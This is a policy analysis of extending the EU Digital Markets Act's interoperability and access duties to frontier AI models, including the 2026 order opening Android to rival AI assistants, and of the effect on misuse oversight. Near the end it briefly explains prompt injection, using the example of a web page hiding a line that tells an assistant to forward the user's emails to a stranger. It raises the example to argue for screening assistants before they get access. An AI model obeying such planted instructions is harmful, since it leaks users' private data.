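# The Digital Markets Act as a Template for Access to Frontier AI Models, and the Effect on Misuse Oversight

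## What would be opened, and what has to be watched

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that makes a few very large technology companies open parts of their platforms to other businesses, including rivals. Its drafters had phones, search engines, app stores and social networks in mind. Researchers have since proposed similar duties for companies that provide frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) argued early on for adding generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) to the DMA. In the United States, Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a separate statute for model providers in *AI Neutrality* (2026).

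The argument for such duties is about competition. Thousands of startups are building products on a few models, and a provider that can cut off a customer has considerable influence over which startups survive. But providers also cut off customers to stop them from using models for fraud or hacking, so a law that limits this power to protect competition will also affect how providers stop misuse.

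### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) covers ten kinds of "core platform service": web browsers, the operating systems of phones and computers, virtual assistants, search engines, cloud computing, online advertising, messaging apps, social networks, sites for sharing videos, and online marketplaces and app stores (which count as one kind). The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and has a position that is entrenched or looks set to become so. The duties apply only to the services that the Commission lists, which include Apple's iPhone operating system but not Apple Maps.

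The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), from its first review of the law, counted seven gatekeepers and 23 services. The gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission planned to add Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2026. It had not confirmed the additions by 6 December, according to Pritchard (2026) in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*.

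The European Union explained in the DMA's preamble why it needed a new law when its competition law already forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Competition law reaches only certain kinds of market power, and a gatekeeper may not be "dominant" in the legal sense. Enforcement also comes after the event, and each case needs a long investigation of complicated facts. By then a digital market may have "tipped", with users and businesses settled on one company for good. The DMA therefore sets a list of duties in advance and applies them whatever effect a company's conduct has on competition. If Apple withholds a phone feature that the law obliges it to share, the Commission does not have to prove that a competitor lost sales.

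Rules like the DMA's cover only the services their drafters could identify at the time. The DMA entered into force in November 2022, shortly before generative AI reached the mass market, and its list of covered services has no separate entry for AI models.

### Four kinds of duty

An access mandate is a legal duty to let others use a system or service. People who call for "opening up" AI models may mean any of four such duties, which require quite different things of a company.

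Interoperability is the ability of two systems from different companies to exchange information and use each other's functions. For example, Apple now has an interface that lets another company's alarm app wake an iPhone's owner without keeping the phone and its screen on all night. The interface is useful only if the app and the phone keep working together every morning.

This alarm clock is an example of vertical interoperability, in which a service works with the platform beneath it. Horizontal interoperability connects competing services of the same kind, such as two messaging apps whose users can write to one another. The DMA requires some of both. Most of what a mandate could open in AI is vertical, such as an application that runs on another company's model or an assistant that runs on another company's phone. Horizontal links matter most where people choose a service because of who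 else uses it, and a chatbot works just as well for a user whose friends don't have accounts. The European Commission reported that consumers surveyed across all 27 member states were more interested in vertical interoperability even for social networks, where horizontal links should be valuable.

Data portability lets people take their data with them when they switch services. Someone with ten years of pictures on a photo service can move them to a competitor without either service having to use the other's functions. This makes it easier to leave a platform, but it doesn't help a business that wants to stay and build on it.

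A non-discrimination rule requires a company to treat similarly placed customers, and its own products, alike. The traditional telephone network worked under such a rule, so a phone company could not give a business it disliked a worse line than its neighbour's. Ramzanali and Rajan trace the idea to duties English courts placed on innkeepers in the fourteenth century. Their version for AI would forbid unreasonable differences in access, speed, price and quality among similar customers. Providers could still charge more for faster service, and the rule would make exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

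Compulsory supply goes further and makes a company provide something it would rather keep. Google collects data on what people search for and which results they click. The DMA obliges it to give rival search engines access to that data, in anonymised form, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The AI equivalent would be an order requiring a developer to sell access to a model it had reserved for its own products.

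In practice the last two can overlap. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule applies only to providers that already sell model access to outsiders, so it would not cover a developer that sold to nobody. But if the law counts the developer's own chatbot as a "customer", refusing everyone else starts to look like discrimination, and the equal-treatment rule in effect requires the developer to supply them.

### Where a request goes

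The AI industry has four layers, each dependent on the ones below. Chips are at the bottom. Cloud companies fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train and run models. Applications are the products that people use directly. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of ChatGPT, an application built on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

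These layers overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and run applications. OpenAI sells access to its models to outside developers whose products may compete with ChatGPT. The model layer is also concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model access, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

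Suppose an employee at a law firm asks a contract-drafting application to tighten a clause. The application adds its own instructions to her request, and perhaps some of the firm's documents. It then sends everything through a model API, the interface through which outside software reaches a model running on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. A digital key sent with the API call identifies the customer, here the company that makes the application. The model generates its text, automated filters may check the input and output, and the answer returns by the same route. The employee may never learn which model wrote the answer, and the model's developer ordinarily doesn't know who she is.

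Often there is another company between the developer and the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. It runs those models in accounts that the developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS does much of the policing itself. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems may look for breaches of AWS's rules or the developer's, and AWS stores inputs and outputs for certain models. Some developers require human review as a condition of access, but AWS staff do the review and the developer does not receive the content.

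These terms can change quickly. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* rules required customers to agree to let AWS share their data with the developer before they could use certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AWS now labels that setting "legacy".

### Levels of access

What a provider controls and what anyone can observe depend on how much access it gives customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, lists seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open models. Four are enough for this section.

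At the most restricted level of access, the customer gets a chat product or something like it. The provider writes the application, runs the model and holds the user's account. It can see the whole conversation and the account it came from, within the limits set by privacy law and its own promises.

With a model API, the customer runs the application instead of the provider. A provider that hosts the model itself still receives every request and can slow a customer down or cancel the key, but it can no longer see who is typing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attach their access controls to a customer's organisation or project, according to the vendor documentation collected in *Beyond Training* (2026). That organisation may be one programmer or the maker of an application with a million users, and in the second case only the maker can tell the users apart. Where a cloud platform hosts the model,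 the model's developer may not see the requests either.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own data to change how it behaves. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a modified version on its own or a cloud company's computers, and the customer sends requests to that version. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, stay on those computers. A provider that hosts the process can therefore inspect both the training examples and the later requests. Fine-tuning still weakens the provider's control, because the customer can now influence the model's behaviour, and training on harmful examples can disable safeguards.

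The last level is the open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made.

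When someone rents hardware from a cloud company to run such a model, the company could watch for misuse instead, but only to a limited extent. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), monitoring the content of that work might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. The company could look for unusual patterns in computing use, but misuse might not use enough computing to stand out.

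Open-weight models also limit what oversight of closed models can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Someone whom a closed provider turns away can therefore use a somewhat weaker open-weight model that no provider monitors. Weaker oversight at the closed providers would matter mostly for the most capable models, for as long as each one stays ahead of the open-weight models.

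### Misuse oversight

Misuse oversight is the work, by a model's provider or anyone else, of detecting, investigating and stopping harmful use of the model. It depends on seeing both the request and the customer, because the request alone often doesn't show whether the use is harmful. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems and find the weak points, may type exactly what a criminal hacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a system designed for this problem, which first detects an attempt to use a sensitive capability and then checks whether that user has passed a review. The detection step saves the provider from having to vet every user, and the check lets it serve the tester while refusing the criminal.

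Knowing the customer is not enough, since a thief can use an honest customer's key. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals with giving cyber defenders access to powerful models, recommends that developers monitor login attempts, the use of access keys, and the volume and timing of requests. These records give some indication of who is using the model without exposing confidential text. Inputs and outputs can reveal more, but a customer may have good reasons not to share them.

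In a chat product, one company knows who the user is, sees the text of each request and can close the account. When an application maker and a cloud platform are also involved, the user's identity, the text of the request and the power to stop it may be split among three companies. An access mandate could create many more such arrangements and require a provider to justify each refusal of access. Would applying the DMA template to frontier models make it easier for customers to switch and for new companies to enter? And how would it affect misuse oversight?

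## How the DMA's interoperability duties work and what they have achieved

The DMA's duties have bound the first gatekeepers since March 2024, long enough to show some of what an access mandate does in practice. Apple has opened iPhone features it used to reserve for its own watches and headphones. But only two small services have connected to WhatsApp, and search companies mostly turned down the data Google first offered them.

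### What each duty requires

The table sets out the five duties on interoperability and data, as the European Union wrote them.

| Duty | Who must open what | To whom | Price | Limits in the clause itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(7) | Operating systems and virtual assistants: the hardware and software features that the gatekeeper's own products use | Providers of other services and hardware | Free | Measures to protect the system's integrity |
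| Article 7 | Messaging services: basic messaging, and later calls | Other messaging services that ask | Free | Measures to protect integrity, security and privacy |
| Article 6(9) | All core platform services: data that a user provides or generates | The user, and third parties the user authorises | Free | None |
| Article 6(10) | All core platform services: data from a business's activity on the platform and its customers' activity | The business, and third parties it authorises | Free | Customers must consent to the sharing of personal data |
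| Article 6(11) | Search engines: ranking, query, click and view data | Other search engines | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory | The gatekeeper must anonymise personal data |

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give others the same access that its own products get. It doesn't list specific features, so the duty grows as the gatekeeper adds features for its own products. For example, if an iPhone can show a picture message on an Apple Watch, it must also be able to show one on a competitor's watch. Competitors have no claim under this clause to anything Apple's own products can't do. According to the European Commission's April 2026 review, the duty applied to four operating systems: Apple's iOS and iPadOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows. No company had told the Commission of a virtual assistant large enough to qualify.

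Article 7 first requires a gatekeeper to let two people on different services exchange text, pictures, voice messages, videos and files. Group chats follow two years after the Commission designates the service, and voice and video calls follow after four. The gatekeeper must publish a "reference offer" with the technical details and terms. Another service can then ask for some or all of the functions, and the gatekeeper has three months to make them work. Users on both sides can decline the connection.

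The gatekeeper also has to preserve the level of security it gives its own users. For WhatsApp, that includes end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so a service that wants to connect has to match WhatsApp's encryption.

Article 6(9), the duty on data portability, lets people obtain the data they have put into a service and the record of what they did there, either as a download or as a continuous feed to another company. Article 6(10) gives businesses similar access to their data. An Amazon seller, for example, can retrieve its sales records automatically and use them to improve its credit score. It can get its customers' personal data only if they opt in and the data relates directly to its products.

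Article 6(11) is the only one of the five duties that lets the gatekeeper charge. Search companies learn from clicks which results people wanted, so a company with few users has less to learn from and its search engine tends to stay worse. Google has the most clicks, and the duty is meant to let other companies learn from them too.

Two further exemptions can apply to any of these duties. The Commission can suspend a duty only if the gatekeeper asks and exceptional circumstances beyond its control mean that compliance would threaten the viability of its business in the EU. The Commission can also exempt a gatekeeper on grounds of public health or public security, either on request or on its own initiative, and in urgent cases it can do so provisionally before finishing its assessment. A gatekeeper may wait up to three months for an answer to either request, whereas it can adopt an integrity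 measure without asking and defend it afterwards.

### How a specification proceeding runs

Gatekeepers can dispute nearly every detail of what a phrase such as "effective interoperability" requires. The Commission can settle the details with a specification decision, a binding order that spells out how one gatekeeper must meet one duty. It can open proceedings on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request. No gatekeeper had made such a request by April 2026, although gatekeepers had complained that the rules were unclear.

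The first two proceedings concerned Apple. One dealt with connected devices such as watches and headphones, and the other with how Apple handled developers' requests for access. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), the Commission opened the devices case on 19 September 2024. It sent Apple its preliminary findings on 18 December, within the three months the law allows. On the same day it published its proposed measures so that outsiders could comment on whether they were technically feasible. It passed all 63 responses to Apple, which sent its own reply on 20 January 2025. An advisory committee gave a positive opinion on 18 March, and the Commission adopted the decision the next day, at the end of the six-month legal limit.

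The Commission needs a separate non-compliance proceeding to fine a company or find that it broke the law, because it can do neither in a specification decision. It can reopen a specification decision if the facts change, if it relied on wrong information, or if the measures turn out not to work.

The devices decision covers nine features. Before it, only Apple's headphones could switch automatically from music on a laptop to a call on an iPhone, and only the Apple Watch had an iPhone app that could reliably run in the background overnight to have news and weather ready in the morning. Apple must now offer other manufacturers solutions that work as well as its own, document them fully, and provide later improvements as soon as its own products get them. The deadlines run from 2025 to June 2027.

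The decision on requests sets deadlines for Apple and gives developers a way to appeal refusals. According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to produce a project plan. Development can then take six, 12 or 18 months depending on its complexity, and the whole process can take no more than 24 months. If Apple refuses a request, it must give its reasons and notify the Commission. The developer can appeal to a review board inside Apple and then go to an independent conciliator, whose costs Apple pays if the developer is a small or medium-sized business. Apple must also keep what it learns from requests away from the teams that make its competing products.

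The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone can use and modify, thought this was too weak and criticised the long deadlines and the loosened requirements on technical documentation (FSFE, 2025). A two-year wait is long for a phone feature and would span several generations of AI models.

### Integrity, security and trust

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, provided it justifies them. How much this allows depends on what "integrity" means. Apple argued that opening the iPhone further would put its users' security and privacy at risk. *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’* (Crofts, 2025) reported that this argument failed because the Commission interpreted "integrity" more narrowly.

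Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the main passages of the devices decision. The Commission relied on the DMA's drafting history, in which legislators considered letting gatekeepers invoke cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but settled on integrity alone. The text of the law supports this reading, because the exception for messaging names integrity, security and privacy, so the drafters evidently knew how to include all three.

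Privacy and security still matter under the narrow reading, because a separate clause requires gatekeepers to follow data protection and cybersecurity law when they comply with the DMA. Apple therefore has to find a lawful way to open a feature, and can't keep it closed just because opening it carries a privacy risk.

The Commission also held that a gatekeeper may not exclude other companies merely because it does not trust them. Trust is a subjective judgement that nobody outside the gatekeeper can check, and "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power". A restriction must therefore rest on something an outsider could verify. For the same reason, the Commission would not let Apple choose which companies or uses should benefit.

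Apple passed the Wi-Fi passwords stored on an iPhone to its own devices so that they could join a network automatically, and the decision requires it to offer other companies' devices the same convenience. MacRumors reported in *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025) that Apple had warned that data-hungry companies were using the DMA to get at users' network details and unencrypted notifications. But the decision lets Apple apply the same user controls and permissions as it does for its own devices. When the European Commission announced the measures in *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025), it said they respect privacy, security and integrity.

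Apple is right that permission is an imperfect safeguard, since someone who taps "allow" while setting up a cheap watch may not know what its manufacturer will do with the data. But Apple also sells watches, and if it could refuse access to any manufacturer it distrusted, it could use that power against the competitors that threatened it most.

The exception would suit frontier models badly if lawmakers copied it word for word. A person who uses a model API to write phishing emails harms other people without damaging the provider's system. A provider may also want to turn away a customer before any proof of harm, and the Commission might see that as the kind of distrust it rejected in Apple's case. The Commission has already been more flexible about AI on phones, since its 2026 decision on Android lets Google certify rival assistants before they can use the most sensitive features.

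### Apple's challenge in court

Apple objects to both the duty and the Commission's interpretation of it. It told the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, that the DMA imposes "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). It argues that the law conflicts with EU protections for security, privacy and property. It has complained that the Commission's decisions force it to give intellectual property to competitors and let officials micromanage the iPhone.

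FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) answers the property argument by pointing out that outside developers and iPhone owners, as well as Apple, contributed to the iPhone's value. This is a reasonable argument for giving developers access, but it doesn't settle how much of its own engineering Apple should have to share for free.

On 8 July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation, according to *Digital services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Apple had also argued that the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) was unlawful. The court refused to consider that argument because the duty was not the legal basis for the designation.

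EU courts may have to rule on the Commission's narrow reading of integrity in two other cases. Apple challenged both specification decisions on 30 May 2025, and FSFE announced in *Apple vs. EU Commission* that it was intervening in one of the cases. As of July 2026, no EU court had ruled on that reading.

### Results on phones and in browsers

By December 2025 Apple had opened several of the nine features, including easier pairing, better notifications and fast direct Wi-Fi connections. It received 102 interoperability requests between May and December 2025, and by its 2026 compliance report it had released solutions in response to 22 requests. Many requests were still within their deadlines, so these figures don't give a success rate. One of Apple's new interfaces lets an app send a text message in the background during an emergency.

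The other two companies did less. Microsoft had released seven solutions, and it now lets other companies' services use the "Copilot" button on Windows keyboards. Alphabet had received 57 public requests for Android by March 2026 and had released nothing in response. All three companies are subject to the same clause, but only Apple was under a specification decision at the time. This is some evidence that the general duty has little effect until the Commission specifies what it requires, though iPhones were also more closed to begin with.

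Formal access can also be useless if it is awkward to obtain. The DMA made Apple allow other app stores, but installing one took many steps. One developer told the Commission that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up. After Apple changed the process in July 2025, that share fell to 25%.

The most striking growth figures come from browsers, but they have little to do with interoperability. They follow from a separate duty that requires gatekeepers to ask people to choose a browser from a list. The browser maker Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These figures measure growth at companies that benefit from the law, and a browser whose users have doubled may still have a small share of the market. They do suggest that many people had stayed with Apple's browser only because it was the default.

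The duties have also had drawbacks. In *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), Apple complained of worrying changes the law was forcing on it. According to Digitec, a Swiss retailer with its own magazine, Apple held back live translation for its AirPods headphones in the EU. Apple had also asked for waivers from five of the nine requirements on connected devices, but the Commission refused, calling its arguments "generic and hypothetical".

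These rules can give a company a reason to delay a feature. If Apple gives its own headphones a new function that the decision covers, it has to make the function available to other manufacturers at the same time. It can do the extra work before launch, or it can make Europeans wait for the feature. Because the choice is Apple's, a delay doesn't prove that opening the feature was dangerous.

A duty that helps some businesses can also hurt others. Google gave comparison sites more space on its search results page to comply with a ban on favouring its own services. Small hospitality businesses then reported that their web traffic or direct sales had fallen by 20% to 30%. Their trade associations said the change had mostly shifted power to the comparison sites, some of which belong to gatekeepers.

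### Results on data

Gatekeepers have built or improved tools for moving data. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), users can now ask Google once and have new data sent every day, week or month. Apple and Google are building a joint tool for moving photos, messages, passwords and app data between an iPhone and an Android phone. A test version came out in December 2025.

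Few people have used the portability tools so far. The Commission counted "thousands" of users and about 40 outside companies that had connected to gatekeepers' data interfaces. Those users are a tiny fraction of the people who could take part, since a platform normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify automatically under the DMA. One of the companies, Fabric, lets people reuse their exported data in other apps and with AI agents, so that those services can be personalized from the start.

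The search-data duty had almost no effect in its first two years. Google offered other search engines a licence to a dataset, and some were interested, but there was no meaningful uptake. They complained that the dataset was too narrow and that Google's anonymisation method had made it much less useful. They also objected to the price and wanted AI chatbots with a search function to be eligible.

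The Commission opened a specification proceeding in January 2026 and issued its decision on 16 July. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026), which covers both Google decisions issued that day, sets out the terms. Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search engine, after anonymising it using a multi-layered method. Chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. A formula determines the price, and sharing must start in January 2027.

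Anonymisation is a difficult compromise. A rare search may be valuable to a small search engine that has never seen one like it, but it is also more likely to identify the person who typed it. The Commission may change the anonymisation method later, including in response to independent evaluation.

The decision also lets Google assess each recipient before sharing data, to see whether the transfer would create serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. Apple could not screen manufacturers on the basis of distrust alone. The rules may differ partly because Apple can withdraw an interface if a watchmaker abuses it, but Google can't retrieve a dataset that someone has already copied.

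### Messaging, spam and social networks

The only messaging services the Commission has designated are Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta published its interoperability offer for WhatsApp in March 2024. The first two services, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected 20 months later, in November 2025. BirdyChat combines messaging with productivity tools, and Haiket transcribes voice messages as people speak. Other companies have expressed interest, but none had connected by the April 2026 review.

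The Commission sees the two launches as confirming demand, but it gave no user numbers for either service. Launches by two startups are also weak evidence, since almost any new messaging company would like access to WhatsApp's users. The offer may become more attractive as it expands. Meta added group chats in September 2025, and calls are due in September 2027.

Connecting two messaging services also makes spam harder to control. Suppose a BirdyChat account sends scam messages to people on WhatsApp. Meta can act on complaints from its own users and stop delivering messages from that account, but only BirdyChat can close the account. Encryption prevents Meta from scanning the messages in transit. The two companies could share information about the sender, but Article 7 limits the personal data they exchange to what is strictly necessary for interoperability, and it does not say whether fighting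 spam counts. Meta could restrict a service that let through a lot of abuse if it could show that doing so was necessary and proportionate.

Nobody can yet say how well this works. The Commission's review gave no figures for spam or abuse in third-party chats, and with only two young services connected, a low level of spam would be weak evidence that it works. Email, which has connected competing providers for decades, is a poor guide because email companies can usually scan messages for spam. The split between an application maker and the provider of the model it runs on is a closer parallel.

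The Commission also had to consider whether to extend Article 7 to social networks such as Facebook. An outside study finished in December 2025 found that connecting them was technically feasible, though some connections would be much harder to build than others. Evidence from interviews and a consumer survey was mixed on whether people wanted this and whether it would increase competition. The Commission decided an extension would be premature because of this mixed evidence and because it was too early to tell whether Article 7 was working for messaging.

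## The 2026 order to open Android to rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission applied a DMA interoperability duty to AI services for the first time. It ordered Google to open 11 features of Android so that competing AI assistants can use them as effectively as Google's assistant, Gemini. The order rests on Article 6(7), which the Commission had already used to open the iPhone to other companies' watches and headphones. An assistant can need far more access than a watch, because it may have to read the screen, listen through the microphone and press buttons in other companies' apps.

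About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's guide to the decision. They could already install ChatGPT or Claude. But Scott Morton (2026) argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, that a rival installed as an ordinary app couldn't do what people most want from an assistant.

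### Booking a taxi by voice

The Commission sorts the 11 features into invocation, context, actions and resources, and a single request can need something from each group. Suppose a woman is cooking, and her phone is on the other side of the kitchen. She wants a rival assistant to book a taxi to the restaurant a friend has just named in a message.

Many Android phones have a dedicated chip that listens for "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, and Google had closed it to assistants that people install themselves. To use one of those assistants, a user with dirty hands would have had to wash them, unlock the phone and open the app. Under the decision, Google must let rival assistants use their own wake words, which must work with the screen off or the phone in battery-saving mode. Google must also share the long press on the home button, which it had kept for Gemini and its Circle to Search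 tool. A long press opens the assistant and gives it the contents of the screen.

The assistant then has to work out which restaurant she means. Android has a central index, AppSearch, that lets an assistant search data from many apps at once. Google limited it to the default assistant, a role only one assistant can hold, so a rival could not use it alongside Gemini. Google must now give rivals the same access, though only to data that both the app and the user have chosen to share.

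Two other features supply context. "Ambient data" is the live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. "Context-aware intelligence" uses inputs like these to offer help before anyone asks, such as suggesting a restaurant while two friends are chatting.

To book the taxi, the assistant has to act inside the taxi company's app. The app may offer a ready-made function that the assistant can call directly. If it doesn't, the assistant can use screen automation, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and works through it as a person would. Google had reserved both methods for Gemini. It must also make eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Maps and Calendar, available to rivals through ready-made functions. A third feature lets an assistant change the phone's settings, such as "do not disturb".

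According to the guide, ready-made functions need the agreement of both the app's owner, here the taxi company, and the user. For screen automation, the guide mentions only the user's consent.

All of this takes computing power. Google must let rivals call Gemini Nano, a family of small models already installed on many Android phones, and get the same performance as its own services do. A rival can also install its own small model and run it under the same conditions as Google's. Background execution lets the assistant finish the booking after the woman goes back to cooking. But Google doesn't have to make a phone do anything its hardware can't support, so an assistant designed to run on the phone may still work badly on a cheap one.

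Google must provide all 11 features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't require a rival to be the default assistant to use them, or hide them behind extra settings. Nearly all of this is due in Android 18, the next major version, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

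The decision gives rival assistants access to the phone's features, but not to any company's frontier model. Google doesn't have to let anyone use the large Gemini models that run in its data centres. Gemini Nano is a limited exception, since the Commission treats it as part of the operating system and Google already let other companies use it. A startup that wants to compete with Gemini on Android must still build a model or buy access to one, and the decision doesn't stop its supplier from cutting it off.

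### From the draft to the final text

The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April 2026 and asked outsiders whether they were complete, feasible and fast enough (*Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*). The final text gave Google more time and control than the draft did.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | Early 2027 for most features | 1 August 2027 at the latest |
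| Several wake words at once | 2027 | 1 August 2028 at the latest |
| Screening | Google may set eligibility criteria | Google may require certification for five features |
| Technical route | Programming interfaces (APIs) required for more of the features | More often, the same functions by a route Google chooses |
| Google's progress reports | A publishable version of every report | A publishable version of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |

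Wolters Kluwer counts 13 features in the draft and 12 in the decision, while the Commission lists 11. The Commission puts access to Google's own apps under ready-made functions, whereas the draft treated it separately. The draft also had a separate item on "proactive suggestions", such as showing a flight number when someone's partner asks for it. That item is gone, but according to the guide, rivals can build such suggestions using context-aware intelligence. A broader right for any app to contribute to and display suggestions seems to have disappeared.

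The change in the technical route could matter more. The draft would have required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register a wake word, but the decision requires only that they be able to register one. As Wolters Kluwer points out, an outsider can call a documented API and check whether it works as described. If Google uses a less visible method, the Commission may have to test a rival against Gemini to check whether Google treats them equally.

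Even the draft was vague about performance. In the Apple case, the Commission set figures for the speed and delay of direct Wi-Fi connections. The draft listed the technical components for wake words on Android but gave no comparable figures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*.

The looser wording also has an advantage, because a duty to provide the same function would still apply if Google replaced an API, whereas an order naming that API might become useless. Google must document its solutions fully and let developers test them before release, so rivals should be able to find many of the faults themselves. They will have less information if most of the progress reports stay confidential.

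### How certification would work

Google may require certification for five "restricted features": ready-made functions in other apps, screen automation, control of the phone's settings, central access to apps' data and context-aware intelligence. In the taxi example, an uncertified assistant could detect its wake word but could not search the index for the friend's message or use Android's tools to book the ride.

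Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and consult other companies and the Commission on them. The final terms are due by 1 May, when Google must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial ones. Developers can seek certification from Google or an independent body.

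Under the main criteria described in Wolters Kluwer's analysis, an assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the risks that arise when software acts by itself. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant withstands them.

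The reasoning requirement is odd as a safety measure, because a simple assistant that only books taxis could fail it while posing less risk than one that passes.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users serious and immediate harm. The developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints. Apple's decision gave developers a similar review inside the company, followed by an independent conciliator. Wolters Kluwer also complains that the text doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and notes that Google's existing tool for disabling harmful Android apps has a record of false alarms.

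These checks protect a phone's owner from a bad assistant but do much less to protect other people from the owner. If a fraudster uses a certified assistant to send scam messages to hundreds of strangers, the assistant may be working as its developer intended. Stopping the fraud would mostly fall to the assistant's developer and whoever supplies its model, and they would need a way to detect it.

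### Google as competitor and examiner

In the Apple case, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper decide which companies deserved access, but Google can now write the conditions its competitors must meet. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction", because many of the criteria depend on whether Google trusts the developer. The five restricted features are also among the most valuable to a rival, since they let an assistant understand what is happening on the phone and act on it.

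The criteria are also hard to check. Testers can measure whether a rival's wake word responds as quickly as Gemini's, but someone has to judge whether an assistant is "adequately" protected, because no simple test can show it. That judgement takes longer and may vary from one applicant to the next. If Google rejects a rival, the Commission will have to work out whether Google had a good reason.

But prompt injection is a good reason to screen assistants that act in other apps. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. A restaurant's web page might contain an invisible line telling the assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The attack may work even if the developer is honest and the user has agreed to everything. A watch that receives notifications can leak private data, but it can't go through someone's apps and place orders.

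*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a paper for the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, argues that earlier interoperability duties mostly concerned technologies such as Bluetooth, which follow a fixed standard that a regulator can test against. By contrast, an AI agent may respond differently to the same request, and the permissions that let it manage a calendar can also expose private messages.

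Wolters Kluwer thinks this difference in risk is the more likely explanation for the Commission's change of approach. The difference is a reasonable basis for screening, but it doesn't explain why Google should be in charge. Gemini reads the same emails and web pages as its rivals, so it is exposed to the same kind of attack. The Commission could limit Google's discretion by having an outside body put Gemini through the same tests. Google would then have little reason to set a standard its own assistant couldn't meet. The guide doesn't specify whether Gemini needs certification.

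Google objects that it has too little control. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run security and privacy for Android, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that outside bodies could give an app access to restricted features "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to consider outside assessments but keep the final decision on granting and revoking certification.

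That description does not mention that, on Wolters Kluwer's reading, Google approves the outside bodies, can revoke certifications and can suspend an assistant in an emergency. If Google could also overrule each assessment, a rival it had rejected would gain little by going to an outside body.

### Security objections

Google has a stronger case when it objects that the Commission left ambient data off the restricted list. The omission means Google can't require certification before an app gets live access to the microphone, camera and screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that any unvetted app could get "continuous, hidden background access". An app that can see the screen might read private messages or a code from the user's bank.

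The Commission's guide says the same conditions on consent and user awareness will apply to rivals as to Google, so "hidden" goes too far. The list still looks inconsistent, because Google can require certification for an assistant that dims the screen but not for an app that monitors it. One possible reason is that ordinary Android apps can already ask for permission to use the microphone and camera. When Wolters Kluwer analysed the measures in July, the Commission had published them without its full reasoning. Google could still restrict access under the integrity exception.

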